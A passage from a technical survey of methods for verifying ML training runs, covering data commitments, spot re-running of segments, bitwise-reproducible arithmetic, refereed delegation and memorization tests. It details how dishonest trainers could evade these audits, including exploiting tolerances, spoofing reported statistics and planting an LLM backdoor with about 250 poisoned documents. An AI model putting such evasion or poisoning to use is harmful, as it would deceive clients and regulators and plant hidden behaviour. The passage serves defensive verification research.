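A trainer can commit to a dataset and never use it, or alternate batches from it with batches from a second dataset it didn't commit to. The Merkle root would be valid in both cases. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* claims only "record integrity" for its commitments, not that the trainer did the computation correctly. The client still has to check the run, either by repeating some of the training steps or by verifying a cryptographic proof of training.

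A proof of training and a check of the data can apply to different datasets. In Sharma's protocol, the company commits to its training table twice. One set of commitments covers the columns, such as everyone's income or everyone's credit limit, and the auditor uses it to check the training. The other covers the rows, one per customer, and the auditor uses it to look for the bank's records. The protocol doesn't prove that the columns and rows come from the same table, so the company could commit to the columns of the stolen data and the rows of a harmless dataset and pass both checks.

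Sharma assumes this doesn't happen, calls the assumption "Consistent DataCommitment", and makes a proof linking the two commitments the first priority for future work. Until someone adds that proof, the bank has to trust the company it suspects of theft on the most important point, which is whether the two commitments match.

A consistent commitment to the data the trainer used doesn't show where that data came from. The trainer might have invented the records, or someone might have flipped the labels before the data was hashed. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) assume in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* that the committed dataset is authenticated, so that the trainer cannot forge or replace it. They note that existing work on proofs of training makes the same assumption and suggest that outside authentication, trusted data sources or additional proofs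 could justify it.

How limiting this assumption is depends on the client. A company that pays for fine-tuning on its own examples can compute the root itself, so it knows that the committed data are authentic. A regulator usually gets the dataset from the trainer and may be trying to find out whether it is authentic.

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) raises the same objection to proofs of training, that they do not guarantee the data came from an approved source. It proposes having an authority, such as a hospital, sign the dataset. The client then has to trust the hospital instead of the trainer. A signature can show that the hospital vouches for a set of scans, but it would still be valid if the hospital had left out the difficult cases.

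## Re-running a random sample of the training steps

A commitment prevents the trainer from changing its account of the training run later, but the account may still be false. The client can test it by picking a few segments, repeating them from the committed checkpoints and comparing the results with the trainer's. A trainer that doesn't know which segments the client will pick risks being caught with every segment it falsifies.

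### The procedure

1. The trainer divides the run into segments and saves a checkpoint at every boundary. For this purpose a checkpoint has to contain everything that affects the next step: the weights, the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random generator, the step-size schedule and the position in the data.
2. At the end of the run, the trainer commits to all the checkpoints in order, usually with one Merkle root.
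3. The client draws k segments at random, using randomness that did not exist when the trainer made the commitment.
4. For each drawn segment, the trainer sends the checkpoints at both ends and the batches in between, with proofs that they match the commitments.
5. The client loads the first checkpoint, repeats the steps, and compares its own end weights with the committed ones.

The client must also check that the segments form a single run from the agreed starting weights to the delivered model. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) describe a system for scientists who want others to confirm their training runs, and point out that their protocol lacks this check, so a scientist could commit the segments of an honest run and then submit a different model.

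The verifier has to draw its sample after the trainer has committed to the whole run. In SciCheck, the trainer commits to one epoch (a full pass through the data) at a time, learns which of its segments the verifier wants, and deletes the others. This reduces the trainer's storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But once the verifier has drawn its full quota of segments, the trainer knows that nobody will check the remaining epochs and can fabricate them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that past draws give no information about later ones. A verifier who starts auditing during training can also reveal its auditing habits. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends waiting until the trainer has handed over every commitment.

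### Proof-of-learning and its repairs

The procedure originated in proof-of-learning, a scheme that Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 for resolving disputes over model ownership. The verifier re-runs some of the logged training segments, starting with those in which the weights changed most. Researchers later found that a cheater could forge logs that passed these checks with less work than honest training.

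Later work repaired the method in several ways. Choi and colleagues derive the starting weights and data order from the data. They re-run randomly drawn segments of training as well as suspicious-looking ones, and measure the error of a re-run relative to how far the weights moved. Newer systems compare gradients instead of weights, or require the re-run to match exactly.

### How close the re-run has to come

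Honest re-runs on different hardware usually differ slightly, so the client needs a rule for how much difference to accept. Let W(i−1) and W(i) be the committed weights at the two ends of a segment, and let Ŵ(i) be the weights that the client gets by re-running it. Choi and colleagues use the error

‖Ŵ(i) − W(i)‖ / [ ½ · ( ‖Ŵ(i) − W(i−1)‖ + ‖W(i) − W(i−1)‖ ) ]

where ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. The top is the gap between the two end points, and the bottom is the average distance that the two versions travelled from the start. The segment passes if the error is below a tolerance ε. For an honest segment, this should happen with probability above 1 − δ, where δ is the rate of false alarms that the client accepts.

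Suppose a model has one weight, which is 2.00 at the start of the segment. The trainer reports 3.00 at the end, and the client gets 3.02 when it re-runs the segment. The error is the gap, 0.02, divided by the average distance travelled, 1.01, which is about 0.02. If the trainer had skipped the segment and committed the same checkpoint twice, the error would be 2, the highest possible value.

If the tolerance ε is too low, the check rejects honest trainers whose hardware rounds differently, and if it is too high, a dishonest trainer can push the weights some distance in a direction of its choice. The client can try to avoid both problems by re-running honestly trained segments several times and setting ε somewhat above the errors it sees, but the range of suitable values may be narrow.

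Nguyen and colleagues set their tolerance at ten times the largest error in the verifier's own honest segments. They divide only by the distance the re-run travelled, so a skipped segment has an error of 1. For a small image classifier, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the verifier's run. About 3% of honest runs still failed. In one dishonest run, a segment passed with an error of 0.58 against a tolerance of 0.65, although the scientist had computed only 35 of its 50 steps.

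Longer segments need a larger tolerance because rounding differences accumulate, and this gives a dishonest trainer more room to alter the model. *OVIG* measures the effect by simulating a trainer who knows the tolerance and adds as much of a harmful gradient as will still pass, trying to change the model's answer in 100 cases where it was least sure. The tests on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, used a limit on the distance between end weights. None of the attempts succeeded with single-step segments, but 31% succeeded with 400-step segments and all of them did with 2,000-step segments. On ResNet-152, an image network, 60% succeeded even with single-step segments.

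OVIG itself compares gradients. Using the same batch, the client computes the gradient at its own end weights and at the committed end weights, and takes the difference for each weight. It then compares the percentiles of these differences with limits calibrated on ten types of GPU. The upper percentiles would show a large change in a few weights, which a single overall distance can hide. None of the targeted changes succeeded under this test at any segment length up to 2,000 steps. At most 0.433% of honest steps failed when the limits were calibrated on the same training setup, and at most 1.1% failed when the limits were applied to a different dataset.

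Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, make training deterministic, so that a re-run on matching hardware and software gives the same bits. They therefore allow no tolerance and reject any difference. All 2,100 steps that they replayed on models of 7 to 14 billion weights matched exactly. However, deterministic training and the record-keeping together made training take 13% to 50% longer on a 7-billion-weight model.

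### How many segments to draw

If a fraction f of the segments is false and the client always recognises a false segment when it re-runs one, then k random draws miss all of them with probability

(1 − f)^k

If a fraction f = 5% of the segments are falsified, checking 59 random segments leaves a 4.8% chance of missing all the falsified ones. The number of segments the checker needs depends on f and hardly at all on the length of the run. Since 59 segments are 5.9% of a run with 1,000 segments but only 0.06% of one with 100,000, checking a long run can take a very small share of the original computation if the cheating is widespread.

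The formula assumes that the client may draw the same segment twice. Drawing without repeats does slightly better, and the difference becomes important when false segments are rare. For a run of 10,000 segments, a client that wants a 95% chance of drawing at least one false segment needs this many draws:

| False segments out of 10,000 | Segments to re-run | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 59 | 0.6% |
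| 100 | 294 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 2,588 | 26% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 95% |

If only one segment is false, the chance of catching it equals the share of the run that the client repeats. Shorter segments make widespread cheating easier to catch, since the client can sample more of them with the same amount of computing, but they don't improve the chance of catching a single false segment. They also require the trainer to store more checkpoints. For a modelled run of a million steps that trains 25 million weights, OVIG's evidence takes up 90.6 tebibytes with a checkpoint at every step and 46 gibibytes with one every 2,000 steps.

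The SciCheck experiments fit the formula fairly well. Nguyen and colleagues trained three kinds of small network, with up to 500,000 weights, and simulated scientists who skipped the last part of training. The verifier re-ran ten segments of 50 steps each. When the scientist skipped 10% of training, between 31% and 49% of runs passed, compared with the 35% predicted by the formula. When 30% was skipped, 2% to 4% passed, compared with a predicted 3%. No run passed with half the training missing. To catch 95% of runs with 10% missing, the verifier would have needed to draw 29 segments. Other simulated scientists flipped the signs of gradients or corrupted labels, which affects every step, and the verifier caught them all.

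### A few hundred documents

Some kinds of cheating need very little false data. One example is planting a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a chosen trigger. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 documents were enough to plant one in language models of 600 million to 13 billion weights. The number hardly grew with the size of the model or its training set.

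Suppose a trainer splits 100 million documents into 10,000 segments of 10,000 each. If it puts all 250 poisoned documents in one segment, a client who re-runs 59 random segments has a 0.6% chance of picking that one. If it puts one poisoned document in each of 250 segments, the client needs to re-run only 119 segments for a 95% chance of picking at least one of them, but must then detect the effect of one document among 10,000. Any practical tolerance for differences between the original run and the re-run might hide that effect. If honest training can be reproduced bit for bit, one changed document is enough to make a segment fail the check. Exact reproduction therefore helps the client detect poisoned documents that are spread out, but it doesn't raise the chance of picking the right segment when they are all in one.

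A small chance of detection may still deter a trainer that has a lot to lose. Jin and colleagues argue that a single detected lie destroys a provider's reputation. OVIG requires the provider to pay a deposit, which it loses if it fails an audit. In the modelled run, a deposit of about $493 is enough when the client audits 5% of the segments, and about $2,436 when it audits 1%. These sums assume that the provider is rational and that the client can estimate how much the provider would gain by cheating. Somebody who wants a backdoor in a hospital's diagnostic model may value it at much more than the client estimates.

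### Adding undeclared data to a real run

Choi and colleagues tested re-running in their GPT-2 experiment, where each of the 18 segments covered 1,000 steps and about 490 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. To simulate a dishonest trainer, they added undeclared data to the first, tenth or last segment. They added either 50% more text from OpenWebText or 5% more in code from GitHub. They repeated the experiment with four random seeds.

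In both versions, the committed end weights were visibly further from the re-run than honest re-runs of the same segment were from each other, so a client could set ε between those two distances. Testing what the model remembered of its declared data revealed no problem, because the model had also trained on all of that data.

The client still has to re-run the right segment. With 18 segments, each re-run takes about 5.6% of the training compute. In this experiment, the extra data made the weights move further in the attacked segment than in neighbouring ones, so the client could look for a spike. A trainer could remove the spike by adding data to every segment, which would raise the whole curve evenly. But then any randomly drawn segment would fail the check, which is why Choi and colleagues always include some random draws. A trainer could also hide the spike by dropping as much declared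 data as it adds, or by temporarily using a lower step size than it reports. The re-run should still differ in these cases, if the client happens to pick that segment.

The smaller addition in the experiment was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens. If the 250 documents of a backdoor had 1,000 tokens each, they would total 250,000 tokens, a hundredth as many. Choi and colleagues concede that they would miss small additions of this kind.

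### Choosing segments that look suspicious

SciCheck and OVIG draw segments uniformly at random, without using anything the trainer reports about the run. A client that uses these reports might find false segments with fewer draws. Choi and colleagues look for sudden changes in the loss on held-out data and unusually large changes in the weights. Such a jump appears, for example, if a trainer joins the beginning of one run to the end of another to hide the data used in between.

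Xia and colleagues turned this idea into a sampling rule and measured what it saves. Their system, ReplayAudit, checks fine-tuning by LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. At each step, the trainer reports the loss and the size of the weight update, and commits to both. After training, the auditor scores each step by how unusual these two numbers are compared with the rest of the run. The auditor then draws about 80% of the sample from the 15% of steps with the highest scores, and the rest from the remaining steps.

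The results depended on the kind of cheating. In 7-billion-weight models trained for 200 steps, the high-scoring group contained 9 of 15 steps with four times the agreed step size, but only 1 of 15 steps where the trainer had skipped the update. Xia and colleagues then worked out how many draws would give a 90% chance of hitting a false step in a 100-step run of a 1.5-billion-weight model, and timed complete audits with that many draws:

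| False steps | Uniform draws | Draws guided by scores | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with the wrong step size | 37 | 12 | 49% less |
| 10 with the wrong step size | 20 | 6 | 67% less |
| 5 skipped updates | 37 | 46 | 38% more |

The audit time falls by less than the number of draws does, because to check one step the auditor has to replay training from the nearest earlier checkpoint. The comparison also makes the method look better than it is, because Xia and colleagues knew which steps were false when they set the number of draws, and a real auditor would not.

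A trainer that knows the rule can also report numbers that look normal. The auditor would catch the false report by re-running that step, but the report makes a re-run less likely. Nguyen and colleagues show how easily this could work. The dishonest trainers in their study hid skipped steps by copying gradient statistics from genuine training and adding a little noise. None of the three anomaly detectors could distinguish these runs from honest ones much better than chance. The random draws, which make up a fifth of the total in ReplayAudit, are therefore the only ones whose odds the trainer cannot influence.

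Xia and colleagues also ran a full audit on a model with 7 billion weights. They planted a false loss report, a false report of an update's size and a skipped update in a run of 100 steps. The auditor drew ten steps and rejected the run at the eighth one it checked, after replaying 34 steps in 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training itself. The audit stopped before catching the other two false steps, which the auditor rejected in separate tests.

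### Re-running parts of a model that the client may not see

A company that pays for fine-tuning of a proprietary model usually cannot get the weights, so it cannot re-run training steps on its own machines. Jin and colleagues designed AFTUNE for this case. The re-run happens on the provider's premises in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read or alter it. The enclave returns only the verdict to the company.

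An enclave has too little memory for a large language model, so AFTUNE divides the training run into blocks in two directions, by steps and by layers. One block might cover 4 layers for 8 steps. The provider records the values that pass between neighbouring blocks, in both directions, and commits to their hashes. Because the output of one block is the input of the next, the blocks form a grid that the client can check block by block.

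The client chooses which blocks to check. In Jin and colleagues' example, the provider has falsified 100 of 1,000 blocks, and a uniform sample of 10 has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them. A client who is worried about poisoned data can instead check the block containing the first layers, where the data enter the network, at every step. If the model has ten blocks of layers, this takes about a tenth of the work of a full re-run and would reveal even a single swapped batch. A provider that expected this check could pass the declared batch through the first block and falsify a later one. Jin and colleagues reply that the provider has to commit before it knows the client's plan.

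AFTUNE's records take up a lot of space. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on 2,048 examples produced between 179 and 304 gigabytes of records. The training took between 128 and 147 seconds, compared with 115 seconds without AFTUNE. The enclave then took 30 to 122 seconds for each block, depending on the block's size. Larger blocks reduce the storage but accumulate more rounding error, so the client has to accept larger differences.

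### A fingerprint at every step

In *Training Witnesses*, the client does not repeat any training. A program on the trainer's machine, the attestor, does the spot checks during the run and signs a record that the client reads afterwards. At each training step,

1. the attestor records a short sketch of the weights, a hash of the optimiser's state and the hashes of the batch;
2. the trainer carries out the step, and the attestor records the new sketch and the new hash;
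3. the attestor hashes these entries together with a secret to get a random number, which selects the step for replay with probability 1%;
4. if the step is selected, the attestor repeats it from the saved state and compares the sketch of the weights, the complete optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight.

The sketch lets the attestor record every step without storing a checkpoint each time. The attestor multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns, which reduces each row of weights to a few numbers. For example, the sketch of a row with three weights might be the single number w₁ + 2w₂ + 3w₃. Changing one weight always changes this number, so a trainer that swaps the weights between steps has to alter at least two to hide it, for instance by raising w₁ by 2 and lowering w₂ by 1. If the sketch keeps l numbers per row, the trainer has to alter at least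 l + 1 weights in that row.

For a model with 2.02 billion weights, recording and replaying increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. At a 1% replay rate, the system detected undeclared, missing and substituted data with near certainty in the amounts that earlier research had found harmful. In these tests, the false data were spread evenly over the run. The earlier arithmetic for segments also applies to steps. The chance of detection reaches 95% only when the trainer falsifies 299 steps. A single false step has a 1% chance of being detected, and at the batch size that Choi and colleagues used for GPT-2, it could contain 250 documents of 1,000 tokens.

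The soundness theorem is weaker still for a trainer that tampers only with the weights and leaves the sketch unchanged, because the attestor then has to hit an altered weight by chance. With 20 sketch numbers per row and 2 billion weights, the theorem guarantees only about a one in ten billion chance of catching each false step. The experiments were more encouraging. They used optimisation to search for changes to a model with 100 million weights that would alter its behaviour without disturbing the sketch, and the sketch exposed every altered model in the reported results. Training on false data normally also changes the optimiser's state, which the attestor compares in full, so the 1% chance per step applies there.

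All of this depends on the attestor, which runs on a computer that the trainer controls. The fast version relies on obfuscation, which means scrambling a program so that others cannot work out or change what it does. The paper calls it an "engineering assumption" that the trainer cannot forge the attestor's behaviour, extract its code or modify it undetected. A trainer that managed this could sign a record of a run that never took place, and the client, who repeats nothing, could not detect it. A cryptographic proof that the attestor ran correctly would remove the assumption but would be slower. Obfuscation may be enough for a public leaderboard of research models, which is what the system was built for, but a regulator has less reason to rely on it when a company has a strong motive to cheat.

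### What the checks cost

| System | What gets re-run | Who re-runs it | Largest model checked | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues (SciCheck) | Uniformly drawn segments | Another scientist | 0.5 million weights | 1.5 to 2.3 times a full retraining |
| *OVIG* | Uniformly drawn segments | A committee of five | 4 billion, of which 25 million trained | 14.3% on top of training, with 5% audited |
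| Xia and colleagues (ReplayAudit) | Mostly steps with unusual reports | The client or its auditor | 7 billion, by LoRA | 13% to 50% longer training, plus the audit |
| Jin and colleagues (AFTUNE) | Blocks of layers and steps that the client picks | An enclave at the provider | 14 billion | 11% to 28% longer training, plus the audit |
| *Training Witnesses* | A random 1% of steps | A program on the trainer's machine | 2 billion | At most 19% longer training |

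These figures are not directly comparable. OVIG's figure is a modeled estimate for a long run that includes the committee's work but leaves out the initial calibration. At that setting, the committee opens 25 of 500 segments, so its chance of opening a false one reaches 95% only if the provider falsifies about 56 of the 500. The paper's attack tests checked every segment, so their perfect detection rate applies only once the committee has opened a false segment.

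SciCheck takes longer than retraining because the verifier first trains a reference model, mainly to set the tolerance and judge the reported statistics. The spot check itself took 0.3 to 1.4 seconds, compared with 6 to 25 seconds for retraining the mid-sized models. A verifier that could get the tolerance from somewhere else would avoid most of this time.

A client that re-runs a segment itself also needs hardware able to run it, which for the largest models may mean a cluster. Choi and colleagues suggest that the client could ask the trainer to repeat a drawn segment with more frequent checkpoints, then draw again among the shorter pieces until one is small enough to check. But this gives a dishonest trainer another chance to escape detection. If it divides a false segment into 100 pieces, it can make 99 genuine and put the whole discrepancy into the last, which a client who draws one piece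 will find only 1% of the time. The client would also have to look for the jump in the weights.

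## Making re-runs match exactly and settling disputes

A client that re-runs a segment needs a tolerance only because honest runs on different machines end in slightly different weights. If training were bitwise reproducible, meaning that different hardware produced exactly the same bits, the client could compare two hashes and reject any difference. It could also settle a dispute between two trainers while doing almost none of the arithmetic itself.

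### Where the differences come from

Because computers round the result of nearly every floating-point operation, a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the numbers 65504, −65504 and 1 in a 16-bit format. Adding the first two gives 0, and adding 1 to that gives 1. Adding the last two first should give −65503, but the format cannot hold that number because numbers of that size are 32 apart. The computer rounds it to −65504, and adding 65504 then gives 0.

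A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units and combines the partial sums in a pattern that depends on the chip and the number of GPUs. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) divided a language model among four GPUs instead of two and found that some of its predictions changed before any training.

Donaghy and colleagues describe three other causes:

- **Multiply-add.** Some chips compute a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.0088 with one rounding and 0.01 with two.
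- **Tiny numbers.** Apple's GPUs replace numbers very close to zero with zero, but NVIDIA's keep them by default.
- **Random numbers.** An ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different random sequences from the same seed.

Each training step starts from the weights that the last one produced, so differences between runs grow. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that repeated runs matched exactly on one type of GPU, but runs on three different types diverged steadily, even with the same software, seed and data order.

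### How a tolerance can add up

A dishonest trainer can use the tolerance to push the weights in its chosen direction in every segment, because the client starts each re-run from the trainer's own checkpoint. If the tolerance is 1% of the distance the weights move in a segment, pushes in the same direction over 1,000 segments can add up to ten segments' worth of movement. Badash and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that "small enough" differences are harmless when the trainer is trying to exploit them.

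### Recording how the trainer rounded

Srivastava and colleagues let each GPU add numbers in its own order and remove most of the resulting differences by rounding. The trainer computes in a 64-bit format and rounds each layer's output to 32 bits. Two GPUs' 64-bit results usually differ only in the last digits, so they round to the same number. But sometimes the results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, as 2.4999 and 2.5001 do when rounded to whole numbers.

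The trainer therefore keeps a log. For each output near a rounding boundary, it records whether it rounded up or down, and it marks the other entries as ones the auditor can ignore. The auditor repeats the training on its own GPU and follows the log wherever its own rounding would differ.

This gave identical weights for every pairing of three types of NVIDIA GPU, in training ResNet-50 (an image network with 23 million weights) and in fine-tuning GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

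The main drawback is storage. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, but the trainer cannot predict which ones, so it has to log them all. For ResNet-50, the compressed log took up 96 megabytes per step. Over the full run of 100 passes through 50,000 images, in batches of 64, that comes to about 7.5 terabytes, while the model's weights take up only about 0.1 gigabytes.

A dishonest trainer can also use the log to influence the final model. If the trainer knows which GPU the auditor will use, it can work out where the auditor will follow the log and choose the rounding there. With n such places, it can choose among up to 2ⁿ models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant a chosen backdoor, since all these models come from the declared data and settings. They also found that differences between GPUs changed the model much less than reordering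 the data did. Their argument is plausible, but they don't prove it and leave the question to future research.

### Imitating the GPU on an ordinary processor

Hawkeye adds no work for the trainer, because the auditor only needs to know which GPU the trainer used. Badash and colleagues ran specially designed matrices through NVIDIA's Tensor Cores, the parts of the chip that multiply matrices, and worked out from the results how the hardware adds. For 16-bit numbers, Ampere chips add the first eight products to the running total, round, then add the next eight. Newer Hopper chips add all sixteen at once and keep one more bit. Both round by cutting off surplus digits, not to the nearest number.

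A program that follows these rules on an ordinary processor matched the GPUs bit for bit in tests on 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices. But it took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro. At that speed, the matrix products in one typical training step of OPEN-1B, the language model of Donaghy and colleagues, would take about five months. Hawkeye also doesn't yet reproduce attention or whole models. For now, it is better suited to checking a single disputed matrix product than to repeating a training step.

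### Fixing the order in advance

Gensyn, the company that trained OPEN-1B, makes every machine add numbers in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of Gensyn's library for this, RepOps. Each entry of a matrix product is a separate sum, so a GPU can compute many entries in parallel while adding the terms of each one in a fixed order. With RepOps, training a Llama model of about 1 billion weights took 67% longer on an A100, a large data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on the smaller T4. This version handled only 32-bit numbers and ran on a single GPU.

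For OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues extended the method to a cluster, ordinary processors and Apple's GPUs. They generally make every machine behave like the most limited one. Since Apple's GPUs replace tiny numbers with zero, RepOps does the same everywhere. In a multiply-add, it always rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. It computes each random number from the seed and the number's position, so the result doesn't depend on how the GPUs divide the work. The GPUs add up their gradients in a fixed order.

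Training OPEN-1B's 1.61 billion weights took 80,957 steps and 29.5 days, including 1.7 days lost to failures and other engineering problems, on six nodes (servers) with eight H100 GPUs each. Gensyn released a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and a hash of the training state for every step. Donaghy and colleagues compared the speed with that of PyTorch, the standard training software, in tokens per second:

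| Set-up | One node | Six nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 (12.2 times slower) | 129,100 (8.8 times) |
| RepOps, mostly 8-bit, as in OPEN-1B | 42,100 (6.8 times) | 217,500 (5.2 times) |
| The same, with a hash at every step | 40,000 (7.2 times) | 169,400 (6.7 times) |

Donaghy and colleagues estimate that reproducibility makes training about 5 times slower, but this figure excludes hashing, which takes about 6 seconds per step, and compares 8-bit training with 16-bit training. Part of the advantage of 8-bit training is that integer sums are exact, so their order doesn't matter and the GPU can use its fast matrix hardware. But the lower precision made the model somewhat worse, with a final loss about 0.2 higher than that of a 16-bit PyTorch version trained on the same data in the same order. The speed gap is smaller on six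 nodes because the cluster's slow network slowed PyTorch more, so a faster network might bring the gap closer to the one-node figure.

### Auditing one step at a time

Gensyn also released a program that repeats a training step on a single consumer device. The program

1. loads the state before the step and rebuilds the step's batches from the fixed data stream;
2. computes the gradients of the 48 GPUs one after another;
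3. adds them in the same order as the cluster did;
4. updates the weights and compares the hash of the new state with the published one.

Donaghy and colleagues do not report how long this takes. Judging by the one-node speed, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step, and a laptop much longer. To check a step between two released checkpoints, an auditor would first have to replay up to 99 earlier steps, or get the training state from someone else and check its hash. Rhyner and colleagues also note that the OPEN-1B paper reports no replay on a different number of devices, although its audit depends on such replays being possible.

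Since nobody could repeat the whole run on one device, Donaghy and colleagues propose that many auditors check a few steps each. Each step must start from the state the previous one produced, so the separate checks cover one continuous run. If honest auditors have reproduced every step from the correct starting weights, the final weights must come from training on the declared data.

If volunteer auditors check only some of the steps, they could miss a false one. If they pick steps at random, about 37% of the steps remain unchecked after 80,957 replays, and covering every step would take around 960,000. Assigning steps to auditors would avoid this duplication, but the client would still have to trust that they did the work, because anyone can report a match without running anything. A reported mismatch is more useful, since others can confirm it by repeating that step. Even complete coverage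 would show only which data the trainer used, not whether the data were harmless.

The auditors also have to rely on RepOps, which is proprietary. If the library contained a flaw, the same flaw would affect the training and the audit, and the hashes would still match. Gensyn has a commercial interest in the method because it sells verifiable computing, and its *Introducing REE* advertises a product for checking models that other companies run. The reported slowdowns are easy to believe, since they make the product less appealing. People outside the company need to test the claim that anyone can audit any step.

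### Making the order irrelevant

A fixed order of addition may not be enough for low-precision training, because AMD and NVIDIA chips round differently inside a matrix product. CertiSum, a method from Rhyner and colleagues, avoids the problem by using sums that need no intermediate rounding. It works with a 4-bit format in which each number is a simple value, such as 0.5, 1.5 or 6, times a power of two shared by all the numbers in its block. Products of such numbers have few digits, so a 32-bit running total can often hold their sum exactly, and an exact sum is the same in any order. CertiSum runs a quick test that can guarantee the total is exact for many outputs, and it computes the others exactly by a slower method.

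Training a model with 8 billion weights for 200 steps gave the same bits on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. In timing tests on AMD GPUs with three models of 8 to 14 billion weights, training steps took 12% to 61% longer than ordinary 4-bit training for the larger inputs. Exact re-runs may therefore need much less computing than they did for OPEN-1B, at least for trainers willing to use 4-bit numbers. But 200 steps is a short test, and a full run could expose other problems.

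### Two trainers and a referee

Even one training step may be too much work for the client. Refereed delegation gives the same job to two trainers and compares their answers, which reduces the client's work to a single operation. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed it for ordinary programs, and Arun and colleagues adapted it to machine learning in Verde.

Suppose a run has 18,000 steps, and one of the trainers secretly swaps the batch in step 11,000.

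1. Both trainers start from the weights, data and settings that the client specified. At the end, each sends a hash of its final state. If the hashes matched, the client would accept the result, but here they differ.
2. The client asks both trainers for the hash of their state after step 9,000. The two hashes match, so the runs diverged later. The hashes differ after step 13,500 and again after step 11,250, but match after step 10,125. Each answer halves the range, so about 15 rounds are enough (2¹⁵ is 32,768). The client finds that the trainers agree after step 10,999 and disagree after step 11,000.
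3. Both trainers repeat step 11,000 and list its operations in order, with hashes of the inputs and outputs of each. The client looks for the first operation where the lists differ. The hash that each trainer gave for its state was the Merkle root of this list, so neither can now change its list.
4. The client decides who is right about that operation. If the trainers disagree about which operation belongs there, the client consults the model's specification. If they disagree about an input, they have to prove where it came from. If they agree on the inputs but not the output, the client recomputes the operation.

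In this example the trainers disagree about an input, the batch, so the client can identify the dishonest trainer by comparing the batch with the agreed data, without doing any training arithmetic. If the client has to recompute an operation, this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

Arun and colleagues adapt the search to large models. Hashing a model with 8 billion weights takes about 15 seconds, so the trainers save only some checkpoints and re-run the disputed stretch when the client needs more detail. The client receives a batch of hashes in each round instead of halving the range. With 20 hashes per round, four rounds are enough for 18,000 steps, and each trainer repeats less than 6% of the run. Storing 20 checkpoints of this model takes a few hundred gigabytes.

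The method depends on re-runs matching exactly. If two honest trainers used different chips and got slightly different weights, the search would end at an operation both had done correctly, and the client might blame one of them.

### One honest trainer, and who pays for the second run

Verde guarantees that the client accepts the correct result if at least one trainer is honest. This holds even if nine out of ten trainers lie, when a majority vote would give the wrong answer. If all the trainers send the same false result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. If they send different false results, the protocol exposes all but one of the liars and accepts the remaining liar's result. The client therefore needs trainers who are unlikely to collude. Arun and colleagues add that the trainers shouldn't share a data centre, where a single fault could affect them all. *Refereed Learning*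 (2025) uses a contest similar to Verde's, between two provers, to compare the quality of models.

The client does little work, but somebody has to do the second run. If the client hires two trainers, it pays at least twice the cost of training, plus the cost of making the arithmetic reproducible. A company that wants a small model fine-tuned might accept this, but few clients could pay for a second run of one of the largest models. The second trainer also needs the data and the starting weights. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the owner of a closed model may share its weights with few auditors or none.

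Optimistic schemes accept a result unless someone challenges it, so they usually avoid a second run. In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, a client who suspects a problem asks an auditor to repeat the training and find the step where the results diverge. A judge who can repeat only a small part of the run then penalises the trainer for incorrect training or the auditor for a false alarm. A trainer that does not answer in time fails the audit.

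According to *Game of Coding* (2026), such schemes need only one honest challenger, but they often leave several days for challenges before a result becomes final. They also break down when honest runs give different results. *TAO* (2025) therefore allows a separate tolerance for each operation. Once the search has narrowed the dispute to one operation, the coordinator checks the result against a theoretical limit on rounding errors. If that limit is too loose to be useful, a committee votes using error limits measured in tests. This avoids the overhead of exact arithmetic but again leaves room for small deliberate changes.

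Penalties deter cheating only if someone is likely to check. An auditor has to repeat the whole run before it knows whether there is anything to challenge. If one trainer in 100 cheats and auditors earn money only when they catch a cheater, the reward must exceed the cost of 100 training runs. Otherwise auditing loses money, and trainers can expect to get away with cheating. Arun and colleagues leave this problem open, but say trainers will need payment both for the original computation and for taking part in disputes.

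## Testing what the model remembers of its training data

To re-run even one segment, a client needs machines that can train the model. The client can also get evidence about the training run by measuring the model's loss on a text, which takes only about a third as much computation as training on it. A language model usually has lower loss on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen, and this difference fades as training moves on to other data. If the checkpoints are genuine, each one should have unusually low loss on the data from the segment just before it.

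Choi and colleagues built several tests on this effect. They define a checkpoint's memorization of a data point d as

M(d, W) = average loss of W on the validation data − loss of W on d

The validation data come from the same dataset, but the trainer keeps them out of training. The memorization jump is the change in M between the checkpoints before and after a segment:

jump(d, i) = M(d, W(i)) − M(d, W(i−1))

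Suppose the average validation loss falls from 3.20 to 3.15 during a segment, while the loss on one document falls from 3.25 to 2.95. The document's memorization rises by 0.25, from −0.05 to 0.20. This is less than the 0.30 drop in its loss because 0.05 of that drop was general improvement, which also lowered the validation loss.

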